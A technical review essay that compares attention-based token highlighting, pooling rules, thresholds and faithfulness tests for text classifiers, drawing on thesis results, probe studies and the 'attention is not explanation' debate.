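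The thesis used this design with its top-k loss at k = 50%, and the preprint used it with the ranked loss and a smaller k. The results below are percentages.

| Study | Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | MAP | Marked share | Document F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 thesis | FCE | 24.82 | 41.62 | 31.07 | 21.93 | 25 | 88.04 |
| 2022 thesis | BEA 2019 | 17.75 | 55.62 | 26.86 | 25.41 | – | 88.06 |
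| 2022 thesis | IMDB-Pos | 7.05 | 65.87 | 12.73 | 14.81 | 33 | 83.31 |
| 2022 thesis | IMDB-Neg | 9.42 | 60.73 | 16.30 | 16.29 | 27 | 88.07 |
| 2023 preprint | FCE | 25.21 | 18.78 | 21.08 | 19.67 | 11 | 81.32 |
| 2023 preprint | BEA 2019 | 20.10 | 20.95 | 20.44 | 19.44 | 13 | 89.07 |
| 2023 preprint | IMDB-Pos | 17.66 | 45.85 | 25.46 | 26.82 | 10 | 91.85 |
| 2023 preprint | IMDB-Neg | 20.42 | 41.22 | 27.27 | 29.78 | 9 | 90.82 |

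In the preprint, compositional soft attention ranks evidence in the reviews far better than ranked soft attention on Longformer. MAP rises from 11.97% to 26.82% on IMDB-Pos and from 16.44% to 29.78% on IMDB-Neg. This is the largest ranking improvement in either study, and it comes from changing what each token vector can contain, with the loss unchanged. On the essays, MAP improves by less than one point. Errors there are often single words, and compositional soft attention tends to give their neighbours high scores too. In the sentence with "more easier", it marked both words but also "and" and "we".

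Bujel and colleagues think that RoBERTa learned to score tokens within each sentence, while Longformer focuses on connections across the document. Neither study isolates this effect, because both the language model and the unit of text changed. RoBERTa alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because with top-k training on the first 512 tokens of the IMDB-Pos reviews, it had a token-level F1 of 9.13%, compared with Longformer's 11.82%. Running Longformer on separate sentences would better isolate the effect.

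### Good rankings with badly placed thresholds

On IMDB-Pos in the thesis, compositional soft attention had a higher MAP than mean soft attention (14.81 against 11.60) but a lower F1 (12.73 against 15.77). It ranked evidence tokens higher but gave too many other tokens a score above 0.5. Bujel attributed this to the loss function and suggested adding a loss that spreads the scores out. Setting k to 50% must have contributed too.

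The preprint's ranked loss and smaller k reduced the share of tokens marked on IMDB-Pos from 33% to 10% and doubled F1. The same changes hurt performance on FCE, where recall fell from 41.62% to 18.78% and precision rose by less than half a point.

Some sentences still have scores on the wrong side of the threshold. In the Jet Li sentence, compositional soft attention marked 32 of the 33 tokens. Its highest scores were mostly on the right tokens, and a threshold of 0.9 would leave only "film", "gangbusters", "that" and "front". But "delivers" scored 0.68 and "want" scored 0.88, so no threshold can keep "delivers" and drop "want".

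A higher threshold would help less in the *Jack Frost* sentence, which was scored by a separate classifier trained on IMDB-Neg. Compositional soft attention marked 24 of its 39 tokens, and 20 of them scored above 0.9, while "dumb" scored 0.01. Someone could choose a better threshold for each classifier by checking it against highlighted documents, but that would again require human highlights.

### Document accuracy and training time

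Sentence-by-sentence reading made document labels less accurate. On IMDB-Pos in the thesis, document F1 was 83.31%, eleven points below top-k soft attention on Longformer and five below a RoBERTa classifier that was given only the first 512 tokens. Bujel attributed this mainly to the rule for stopping training, which was based on the total loss, including the token losses. In a trial, using document F1 to decide when to stop reduced the problem.

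The preprint's results support that diagnosis for the reviews. Document F1 on IMDB-Pos was 91.85%, less than one point below ranked soft attention, and on IMDB-Neg the gap was about three points. The essays remained a problem, with gaps of about eight points on FCE and four on BEA 2019. The FCE gap amounts to only about five of the 66 test documents, so it could be chance. If the loss is real, it may be because examiners' grades depend partly on how sentences connect, which this design can't model until the final layer.

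In the preprint, training was faster than with ranked soft attention on Longformer. One pass through the IMDB-Pos training data took 436 seconds instead of 618, and one pass through BEA 2019 took 141 seconds instead of 351. Reviews in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark average 774 tokens and about 37 sentences, or 21 tokens per sentence. Comparing each token only with those in the same sentence therefore takes about 16,000 comparisons per review. Full self-attention would take about 600,000, and Longformer with a 512-token window would take up to 400,000. Training time falls much less than the number of comparisons because self-attention is only part of each layer's computation. Memory remains a limit because the final layer needs the vectors of the whole document at once.

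### Evidence from other studies

No replication of these comparisons seems to exist. Bujel's March 2023 preprint has not been revised, and its agreement with the earlier study isn't independent confirmation because Bujel ran both. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) tests related ideas without repeating the comparisons. It adds a penalty for spreading attention widely, supervision from a heuristic, or supervision from human highlights, and each improved agreement with annotators to some degree. The paper also finds that the layer that puts words into context is crucial for finding plausible tokens, which is consistent with the large effect of reading sentences separately.

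Training on human highlights greatly improved token selection on the same reviews in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. They trained on 25,000 additional labelled reviews and kept the highlights for both labels. Without any highlights in training, selecting the tokens with the most attention gave a token-level F1 of 27.7%. Training attention on 1,200 highlighted reviews raised this to 43.1%, and their best method, which predicts the label first and then extracts evidence for it, reached 46.3%. These figures aren't comparable with Bujel's, because keeping highlights for both labels roughly doubles the base rate of highlighted tokens.

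Training with highlights doesn't improve every design. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on film reviews, a version of Lei and colleagues' extractor had a token-level F1 of 0.32 when trained on labels alone and 0.29 when trained on both labels and highlights. The highlights did help it select whole phrases that overlapped with phrases people had marked.

With slightly more than a hundred highlighted reviews, Pruthi and colleagues' own method beat the best method without highlights by a wide margin. DeYoung and colleagues' annotators took about five minutes per review at $8.50 an hour, so highlighting a hundred reviews would cost about $70. Bujel tuned the losses on development sets that already contained more than a hundred highlighted reviews.

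## Using the mean or the top k to form the decision or to choose what is shown

Besides being part of the loss, a mean or top-k rule can combine a classifier's tokens into a decision or select the tokens a reader sees.

### Four tokens pooled in four ways

Suppose a review consists of the tokens "slow but deeply touching". A linear classifier turns each token's vector into a prediction u_i, which is positive if the token is evidence for a favourable label. The token scores are 0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so with β = 1 the attention weights are 0.20, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.45. The table shows what each token adds to the total under four pooling rules.

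| Token | Prediction u_i | Attention-weighted | Mean | Maximum | Top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −2 | −0.40 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| deeply | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| touching | 3 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Total | | 1.25 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

All four totals are positive, so the label is the same, but a reader can learn different things from each rule. With the mean, the reader can see that "slow" counted against the label and by how much. With attention pooling, the reader needs the predictions as well as the weights to see this, because the weight of 0.20 for "slow" doesn't show which way the word counted. Maximum pooling identifies only "touching", and the prediction for "slow" could be −200 or 2.9 without changing the total.

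*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a rule that weights each prediction by the softmax of u_i/φ, where the temperature φ is a fixed number. In the example, the total is 2.62 when φ = 1. As φ increases from very small to very large, the total falls from nearly the maximum, 3, to nearly the mean, 0.5.

### When the contributions are exact

If the decision is the mean of N per-token predictions u_i, each token contributes exactly u_i/N. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of pooling to draw heatmaps of token scores. Averaging the token vectors t_i before applying the linear classifier w gives the same total, because w · (Σ t_i / N) = Σ (w · t_i) / N. If a sigmoid then converts this total into a probability, the contributions add up to the total but not to the probability.

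A non-linear layer after the average removes this property. Suppose the mean of 0.50 passes through a unit that subtracts 0.25 and replaces negative results with 0. The output is 0.25. Setting the contribution of either "touching" or "deeply" to zero lowers the output to 0, while setting that of "slow" to zero raises it to 0.75. The tokens therefore change the output by 0.25, 0.25 and −0.50, which sum to 0 although the output is 0.25. No token has a fixed share of the output, because the effect of each depends on the others.

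In Bujel's classifiers, the document vector c passes through a tanh layer before the final sigmoid, so the attention weights show exactly how the token vectors were averaged to form c, but not how much each token contributed to the label.

Even exact contributions belong to token vectors rather than words, since a transformer's vector for "touching" may also encode "slow".

### Multiple-instance learning

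Pooling rules have a longer history in multiple-instance learning, where the training data are "bags" of items and only the bags have labels. In the standard version, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item. Rei and Søgaard's maximum loss is based on the same assumption about sentences.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish instance-level classifiers, which score each item and pool the scores, from embedding-level classifiers, which pool the items' vectors and classify the result. They consider the mean a bad way to pool scores but a possible way to pool vectors. If one item in a bag of 100 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the mean score is 0.01, a poor estimate of the probability that the bag is positive. But a classifier that receives the mean vector can learn that even a small shift in some direction matters.

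The instance-level design provides a score for each item, while the embedding-level design usually predicts the bag's label better. Ilse and colleagues combined the two by taking a weighted average of the item vectors, using learned weights that a small network with a softmax computes from those vectors. They describe these weights as a proxy for item scores.

They tested the rules on microscope images of tissue. Each image was cut into small patches and labeled only as a whole. The breast dataset has 58 images and the colon dataset has 100. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

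| Pooling | Breast cancer | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of scores | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Mean of scores | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| Maximum of vectors | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| Mean of vectors | 74.1 | 86.0 |
| Attention over vectors | 74.5 | 90.4 |

Averaging vectors worked better than averaging scores in both datasets, as Ilse and colleagues expected. Attention was clearly ahead only on the colon images. In the printed colon example, the heatmap of attention weights matched the marked cells well, but the paper gives no measure of this agreement across images.

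The results also don't transfer directly to text, because the network computes each patch's vector from that patch alone, so a high weight points to something in the patch. Among the text classifiers, compositional soft attention comes closest to this, because it processes each sentence separately.

### Pooling in probes on long inputs

Most recent comparisons of pooling rules concern probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations (the vectors it computes while processing a text). These studies measure how well a probe labels whole texts. They don't test whether high-scoring tokens agree with human highlights.

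The differences are largest when a small amount of evidence is hidden in a very long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested the probes on harmful requests inserted into large collections of code, and on harmless long prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

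| Pooling | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest rolling mean | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest token score, summed over several heads | 0.4% | 7.76% |

The mean fails because of dilution. A request of 1,000 tokens makes up all of a short prompt but about 0.1% of a prompt with 900,000 tokens, and the researchers chose the decision threshold on short prompts. (The mean probe is also linear, while the others first transform each vector with a small network, so pooling isn't the only difference.)

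Softmax attention has a similar problem. Suppose one token's x value is 10 higher than that of every other token. Its weight is e^10 / (e^10 + n − 1), which is 69% among 10,000 tokens but only 2% among 900,000. The soft attention layer in Bujel's classifiers can dilute a token's weight in much shorter texts when β = 1. If one token in a 686-word review scored 0.99 and all the others scored 0.01, that token would have 13% of the weight. With β = 2, it would have 93%.

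Taking the maximum score avoids diluting evidence, but each additional token adds a chance of a false alarm. If each token in a harmless prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, 10,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 1% of the time and 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The rolling mean is a compromise that takes the highest attention-weighted average score across windows of ten neighbouring tokens. It kept both misses and false alarms low without training on long prompts, which was 22 times as expensive.

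Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, compared pooling rules for detecting factual errors in answers written by language models. In their max-pooling method, a small network turns each token vector into 256 features. Max pooling then keeps the highest value of each feature across all tokens, so different features can come from different tokens. Because the final layer is linear, each feature's contribution can be computed exactly and traced to the token that supplied it.

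The next table shows their results for the longest answers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer with errors scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows HaMI, an earlier detector that averages the highest 10% of its token scores.

| Model that wrote the answers | Average tokens | Mean | Maximum | Top 10% (HaMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 391 | 0.851 | 0.861 | 0.818 |
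| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 922 | 0.728 | 0.849 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 983 | 0.742 | 0.788 | 0.783 |

The maximum was best in all three cases, but its lead over the mean didn't consistently grow with length. For the two larger models, there were only 69 and 35 faulty answers for training, so those comparisons are less reliable.

Fujikawa and Sato also explain why a model might learn faster from sparse evidence with the maximum than with the mean. If s of a document's T tokens are informative and the features of all the others are zero, the ratio of the squared gradient under the maximum to that under the mean grows at least as fast as (T/s)², which is 10,000 for 10 informative tokens in 1,000. But the maximum needs suitable features. On short answers, it beat the mean in all twelve comparisons when the network transformed the vectors before pooling, but lost nine of the twelve when pooling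 came first.

The maximum has no general advantage on shorter texts. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of text, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The average AUC was 0.770 for both the mean and an attention-weighted rule, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. Many of the properties, such as an academic tone, are spread throughout a passage, so averaging loses little.

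In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the last token did better than the maximum in all six comparisons, but the probe was trained only on last tokens, so the comparison favoured the last token.

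Learned attention isn't a safe default either. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), a probe on Qwen2.5-14B classified banking questions with 85% accuracy when it averaged the vectors and 66% when it used attention. The choice of rule mattered most on the shortest inputs there, whereas in the Gemini experiment the mean and attention failed on the longest. The best rule therefore depends on how much of the text is evidence and whether the training texts resemble those the classifier will be used on, as well as on length.

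### Thresholds and top-k displays

After a classifier has scored the tokens, someone has to decide how many to show. A fixed threshold of 0.5 can mark no tokens, which is correct for a document without evidence, or all of them, as it does with weighted soft attention.

A top-k display always marks k% of the tokens. Under ranked soft attention, the "ludicrously conceived" sentence scored 0.00 throughout. If an entire unfavourable review did the same, a threshold would leave it unmarked, but a top-10% display would still highlight about one word in ten as praise. The heatmaps of Ilse and colleagues have the same weakness because the weights in each image are rescaled so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. Even an image of healthy tissue would therefore have a patch at full intensity.

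A top-k display also limits the precision or recall of its marks, depending on how much of the document is evidence. If a share e of the tokens is evidence and the display marks a share k, precision can't exceed e/k when k is larger than e, and recall can't exceed k/e when k is smaller. With k = 10%, precision is at most 20% in a document with 2% evidence, and recall is at most 25% in one with 40%.

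Half the IMDB-Pos test reviews contain no evidence, so marking a fixed share of every review greatly lowers F1. Suppose a classifier ranked all the highlighted praise in each review above everything else, and no review had more than 10% praise. Showing the top 10% of every review would give an F1 of only 54%, because all the marks in unfavourable reviews would be wrong. Showing marks only in favourable reviews would raise F1 to 85%. Classifiers label these reviews correctly more than 90% of the time, so hiding the marks when the predicted label is negative is a simple improvement.

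A top-k display can't repair a poor ranking, such as that of weighted soft attention on IMDB-Pos. It would only show fewer tokens.

### Tuning the threshold

A developer who has some human highlights can try several thresholds and keep the best. Which threshold is best depends on the measure. F1 equals 2C/(M + H), where C is the number of correct marks, M the number of marked tokens and H the number of human-marked tokens. If another token is evidence with probability p, marking it adds 2p on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is greater than F1/2.

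For a classifier with an F1 of 25%, marking a token is therefore worthwhile if it has a better than one-in-eight chance of being evidence. A threshold tuned for F1 is more lenient for a poorer classifier. The same calculation for F0.5 gives a limit of 0.8 × F0.5, which is 20% for a classifier with an F0.5 of 25%, so F0.5 is the better target if readers need a short selection.

A tuned threshold may also fail on new texts. On the BEA 2019 sentences, LIME ranked errors better than random scores did, but its F1 was only 2%, probably because the threshold chosen on development data was too high for the test sentences.

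### A different length for each document

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose the number of tokens separately for each document, without human highlights. Their method needs a ranking of the tokens and a maximum length N, and works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and record the probability of each label.
2. Mask the highest-ranked token, run the classifier again, and measure how far the probabilities have moved.
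3. Mask the two highest-ranked tokens, then three, and so on up to N.
4. Show the selection that moved the probabilities furthest.

They tested six ways of ranking tokens on four datasets, with N set to 10% of the text for medical abstracts and 20% for the others. The average selection fell from 10% to 7% on the abstracts and from 20% to 15% or 16% on the other three.

Masking the shorter selections often affected the prediction at least as much as masking selections of length N. On the abstracts, the effect was 1.0 to 1.5 times as large, depending on the ranking and on whether the tokens had to be adjacent. On short film-review sentences, it was 0.7 to 1.0 times as large. On their own, the shorter selections usually supported the original prediction less well than the longer ones did, unsurprisingly, since they contain less text.

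This evaluation somewhat favours the method, because the method selects tokens by the effect of masking them and the evaluation measures a closely related effect. *Variable Instance-Level Explainability for Text Classification* (2021), an earlier preprint by the same authors, measured how far the classifier's F1 fell after masking. When tokens were ranked by attention, masking them lowered F1 on the medical abstracts to 46.0% with fixed-length selections and to 36.8% with the shorter variable ones. On the film-review sentences, the figures were 69.7% and 71.1%, so the variable length helped on the long texts but not on the short ones.

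A fixed percentage is especially awkward for short texts. In the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a 20% limit selected only "incredibly", while the flexible method with a 40% limit selected "incredibly dull".

The search starts at one token, so this method also marks something in every document. A developer could let it mark nothing, for example by requiring the selected tokens to change the prediction more than the same number of random tokens does. The method is also slow, because each candidate length requires another run of the classifier. Increasing the length in steps of 2% of the text made the search seven times as fast on long documents, with similar results.

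### The self-attention baseline

Bujel's studies also include a top-k display that doesn't need a soft attention layer. It shows the tokens that receive the most attention from the classification token in the last layer of an ordinary Longformer classifier. The thesis sets k to 10%. The preprint bases k on the share of evidence in each dataset, and its precision and recall imply that it marked 11% to 12% of tokens in the essays and 6% to 7% in the reviews. The table compares the results with random marking, as percentages.

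| Dataset | Precision, self-attention | Precision, random | MAP, self-attention | MAP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCE | 16.61 | 14.99 | 14.67 | 15.91 |
| BEA 2019 | 15.16 | 12.47 | 13.76 | 16.68 |
| IMDB-Pos | 4.80 | 3.72 | 7.85 | 8.46 |
| IMDB-Neg | 4.65 | 4.23 | 9.03 | 9.90 |

Self-attention had a lower MAP than random scores on all four datasets. Its precision was slightly higher than random, so a few pieces of evidence may have received a lot of attention while most received very little. F1 on the reviews was about 6%, the same as for random marking.

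Bujel suspects that part of the problem is that the weights must sum to 1, which leaves few tokens with high scores. This would explain low recall with a fixed threshold. It wouldn't explain low recall with a top-k rule or the low MAP, because both depend only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when all the weights are divided by the same number.

A more likely reason is that training does not reward the last layer for attending to evidence. If a comma's vector already encodes the reviewer's verdict, attending to the comma can work as well as attending to "corny". Tokens without content that attract unneeded attention could also take up places in the top k. Neither study tests these explanations.

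How attention weights are combined can make a large difference. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about short passages and checked whether attention ranked the words of the answer highly. Attention rollout, which multiplies the full attention matrices of all layers, scored 0.147 on a measure similar to average precision, against 0.113 for random scores. Taking each token's strongest attention from any head in each layer and multiplying these values across layers scored 0.601. Both methods' scores are for the best step in generating each answer, which makes every method look better. The passages averaged only 169 tokens, but the result suggests that testing Longformer's last layer alone may miss some of what its self-attention contains.

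### Sparse attention

Sparse attention selects tokens as part of the decision, by giving some of them a weight of exactly zero. One version, sparsemax, replaces the softmax with

a_i = max(0, x_i − τ),

where τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. For x values of 1.1, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.1, τ is 0.15 and the weights are 0.95, 0.05, 0 and 0. Softmax would give 0.56, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.06. The first two tokens form the selection, and no one has to choose a threshold or a k.

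The number of selected tokens still depends on the scale of the x values. No weight can exceed 1, so τ is at least the highest x minus 1, and any token more than 1 below the highest gets no weight. Doubling the four values leaves only the first token, with a weight of 1. If all the values are equal, every token gets the same weight, and all are selected. Sparse attention, like a top-k display, always marks at least one token.

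*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) proposes sparse attention as an indicator of important words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister and colleagues, 2021) questions this idea. A word left out of the selection can still affect the decision, because other vectors may encode it even when its own weight is zero.

### Choosing a rule

The right choice depends on how much evidence the documents contain and how much that amount varies. A developer can proceed as follows:

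1. Highlight the evidence in a few dozen documents of each label, and record its share in each document as well as the average.
2. Choose the pooling rule. The mean suits evidence that is spread throughout the text. For a few relevant tokens in a long text, try the highest rolling mean, or attention trained on texts of realistic length. If readers need exact contributions at the last step, average linear per-token predictions.
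3. Compare the ranking with random scores on the highlighted documents. If its MAP is no better, don't show the marks, because no cut-off will help.
4. If some documents contain no evidence, use a threshold, or show the top k% only when the predicted label is positive. Hiding marks in this way doesn't suit the learners' essays, because advanced learners make errors too.
5. If the share of evidence is similar in all the documents that contain any, set k to that share. If it ranges from, say, 2% to 40%, tune a threshold on half of the highlighted documents and check it on the other half.
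6. If nobody can highlight documents, choose each length by masking, with an upper limit and the option of marking nothing. The selected tokens will be ones that affect the prediction when masked, but people may not recognise them as evidence.

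## Whether a high attention score means that the token mattered

A high score gives a token's vector a large weight in the document vector, from which the classifier predicts the label. But the token's effect on the prediction also depends on what its vector contains, and that vector may encode other words. The highest-scoring tokens therefore did not necessarily decide the label.

### What the weight leaves out

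Suppose a review consists of the tokens "film", "long" and "superb", with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. With β = 1, their attention weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A linear classifier turns each token's vector into a value, and the label is positive if the weighted sum of the values is above 0. The last column shows the sum without each token, after rescaling the other two weights to add up to 1.

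| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Contribution | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | +0.27 |
| long | 0.9 | 0.45 | −1 | −0.45 | +1.09 |
| superb | 0.2 | 0.10 | +6 | +0.60 | −0.50 |

The total is +0.15, so the label is positive. A threshold of 0.5 marks "film", which contributes nothing, and "long", which counts against the label. The decision flips only when "superb", which is unmarked, is removed.

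If u_i is a token's value and T is the total, removing the token changes the total by

a_i / (1 − a_i) × (T − u_i).

A token whose value equals the total therefore has no effect, however high its score. The formula requires only that the weights sum to 1, so it holds for both softmax attention and normalised sigmoid scores. Bujel's classifiers have a tanh layer after the average, so the formula gives the exact change in the document vector, with c in place of T and t_i in place of u_i, but not the exact change in the output.

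Squaring the scores (β = 2) makes it harder for one unmarked token to determine the label. A token that scores 0.2 needs a value 4.5 times as large to outweigh a token that scores 0.9 with β = 1, and about 20 times as large with β = 2. In the example, β = 2 would give a total of −0.34, and "long" would determine the label.

But squaring can also give one token a large share of the weight in a document where no tokens are marked. Suppose that in an unfavourable review of 686 tokens, one token scores 0.02 and all the others score 0.001. With β = 2, the token at 0.02 has 37% of the total weight in the document vector, but a reader would see no evidence marked in the review.

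### A score belongs to a position

A highlight appears on a word, but the score applies to the vector at that word's position. Take the classifier that labels any text containing "frost" as negative. If self-attention has copied information about "frost" into the vector for "corny", the soft attention layer can give "corny" a high score and "frost" a low one. Setting the weight of "corny" to zero might then change the label, and so might deleting "frost" from the text, but only deleting a word shows whether the decision depended on that word.

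This mixing of information can also make the weights almost irrelevant. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, studied LSTMs with softmax attention and a linear output layer. In such a network, the output before the final sigmoid is the attention-weighted average of the outputs each token's vector would produce alone. In one film-review sentence, most tokens' vectors alone gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. On a set of news articles, the average token's vector gave the predicted label a probability of 0.89. When the tokens' outputs are this similar, almost any weights lead to the same label. Bujel and colleagues suspect this happened with RoBERTa.

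### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) started a long debate with *Attention is not Explanation*, which compares attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The first is the gradient, or how much the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input. The second is how much the prediction changes after deleting the word. Most of their results are for LSTMs with softmax attention, but they also trained networks that process each word without its context, for contrast.

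They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table gives average τ values, as a range where the two classes differed.

| Task | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, no context | Deletion, LSTM |
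|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

Agreement was much stronger without context, partly because of how the gradient measure was computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so without context, each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But agreement with the deletion measure, which has no such built-in link to attention, was also stronger without context, by about 0.375 on average.

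Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and deletion are not ground truth, and that the arbitrary order of many irrelevant words can lower τ. This noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, yet on nearly every dataset those two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

The results should largely carry over to sigmoid scores, because the weakness seems to come from the contextual vectors. Replacing softmax with a normalised sigmoid does not change those vectors, which RoBERTa and Longformer produce by mixing information across tokens through many layers of self-attention.

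### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.

Jain and Wallace then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the predicted probability of a positive label was 0.01 with both. Such alternatives were common on most tasks. However, changing the attention did change the prediction for hospital notes that the network classified as describing diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words reliably indicate diabetes, so the network needs to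 attend to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search detaches the weights from the network that computes them. The search also chooses new weights separately for every text. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens, so many sets of weights can produce the same output, a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

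To make the test fairer, they trained whole new networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. They measured how much the attention differed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69. On film reviews, a network with a divergence of 0.62 had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes notes, a network with a divergence of 0.65 had an F1 of 0.690, against 0.775 for the original. So networks can often learn a very different attention pattern without a drop in F1, but not on every task.

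Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention comes from training a simple network that couldn't see any word's context and giving it fixed attention weights from other sources. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The LSTM's weights therefore identify words that are useful for predicting the label. But the LSTM itself may not have used those words, since it could have taken the same information from other positions.

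The two papers disagree partly about whether an explanation has to be faithful. Alternative attention weights that give the same prediction are a serious problem if it does, as Jain and Wallace require, but harmless if it only has to be plausible.

This problem affects sigmoid scores more than softmax weights. Multiplying all the sigmoid scores by the same factor leaves the prediction unchanged, so a different set of marks can be found without a search. The added losses push the scores towards a particular level, but that level depends on targets such as k, not on what the decision requires.

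### Whether the task needs attention at all

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained LSTMs whose attention weights were always equal. F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of their two news datasets. They dropped both news datasets from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) likewise found that learned attention made little difference in text classification, and warned against generalizing from text classification to other tasks.

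A developer can easily run this check on a soft attention classifier by replacing the learned weights with equal ones, retraining the classifier and comparing the accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the task doesn't require the classifier to select tokens. The scores might still match human highlights, because the minimum, maximum and added losses also shape them, but there would be little reason to treat them as causes of the decision.

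### Removing the tokens with the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained networks, rescaled the rest and recomputed the prediction. Because they intervened after the layers that mix context, they tested only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the final layers, which is a minimal requirement for attention to serve as an explanation.

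The networks used softmax attention to sort questions into ten topics or predict review ratings. In one design, the final attention layer weighted sentences instead of words, and documents averaged 4 to 16 sentences. Removing the sentence with the most attention usually affected the prediction more than removing a random one. But in more than four-fifths of the documents, neither removal changed the decision.

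Serrano and Smith then removed items in order from most to least attention until the decision changed. They compared this order with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the predicted label responds to each attention weight. In every network that processed context, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

The three-token example shows why gradients can help. The gradient of the total with respect to a weight is the token's value, which is exactly what the weight leaves out. Multiplying the weight by the gradient gives each token's contribution: 0 for "film", −0.45 for "long" and +0.60 for "superb". For sigmoid scores, multiplying each score by its own gradient gives

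β a_i (u_i − T),

which is −0.07, −0.52 and +0.59 in the example with β = 1. A developer can compute this for any soft attention classifier in one backward pass, the same operation that training uses. With a tanh layer after the average, it is an approximation that holds for small changes.

The gradient doesn't solve the problem of mixed context, though. Serrano and Smith compared LSTM-like recurrent networks, networks whose vectors each encode only a word and its near neighbours, and networks without context. Decisions changed after far fewer removals in the narrow-context networks than in the recurrent ones, and after the fewest in the networks without context. In those last networks, ranking by attention generally worked about as well as ranking by the gradient, or better.

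Chrysostomou and Aletras provide the evidence most relevant to Bujel's classifiers, because one of their networks has a single attention layer on top of BERT. They deleted words from the text itself, so their test also detects information that has moved between positions. The table shows the average percentage of tokens they had to delete before the decision changed. A lower percentage means a better ranking.

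| Order of deletion | BERT | Network without context |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 59% | 41% |
| Attention × gradient | 52% | 17% |

Without context, adding the gradient greatly improved the ranking, so the missing information was mostly the value of each vector. With BERT it helped much less, probably because a gradient at the attention layer still refers to positions, while the deletion test removes words. BERT's decisions weren't simply harder to change, since ranking words by the effect of deleting each one alone reduced the figure to about 44%.

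These networks used softmax, but the argument from contextual vectors also applies to a sigmoid layer on RoBERTa or Longformer. Compositional soft attention should do better because a token's vector can encode only its own sentence, so if the method marks the wrong word, the word that mattered is probably in the same sentence. Nobody seems to have tested this by deleting tokens.

### Tokens that count against the label

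Even a token with a large effect can be misleading when it is highlighted as support, as "long" was in the example. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this error, which removes the token ranked most important in an explanation and measures the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the token was marked as support but confidence rises without it, the explanation has the direction of the token's effect wrong.

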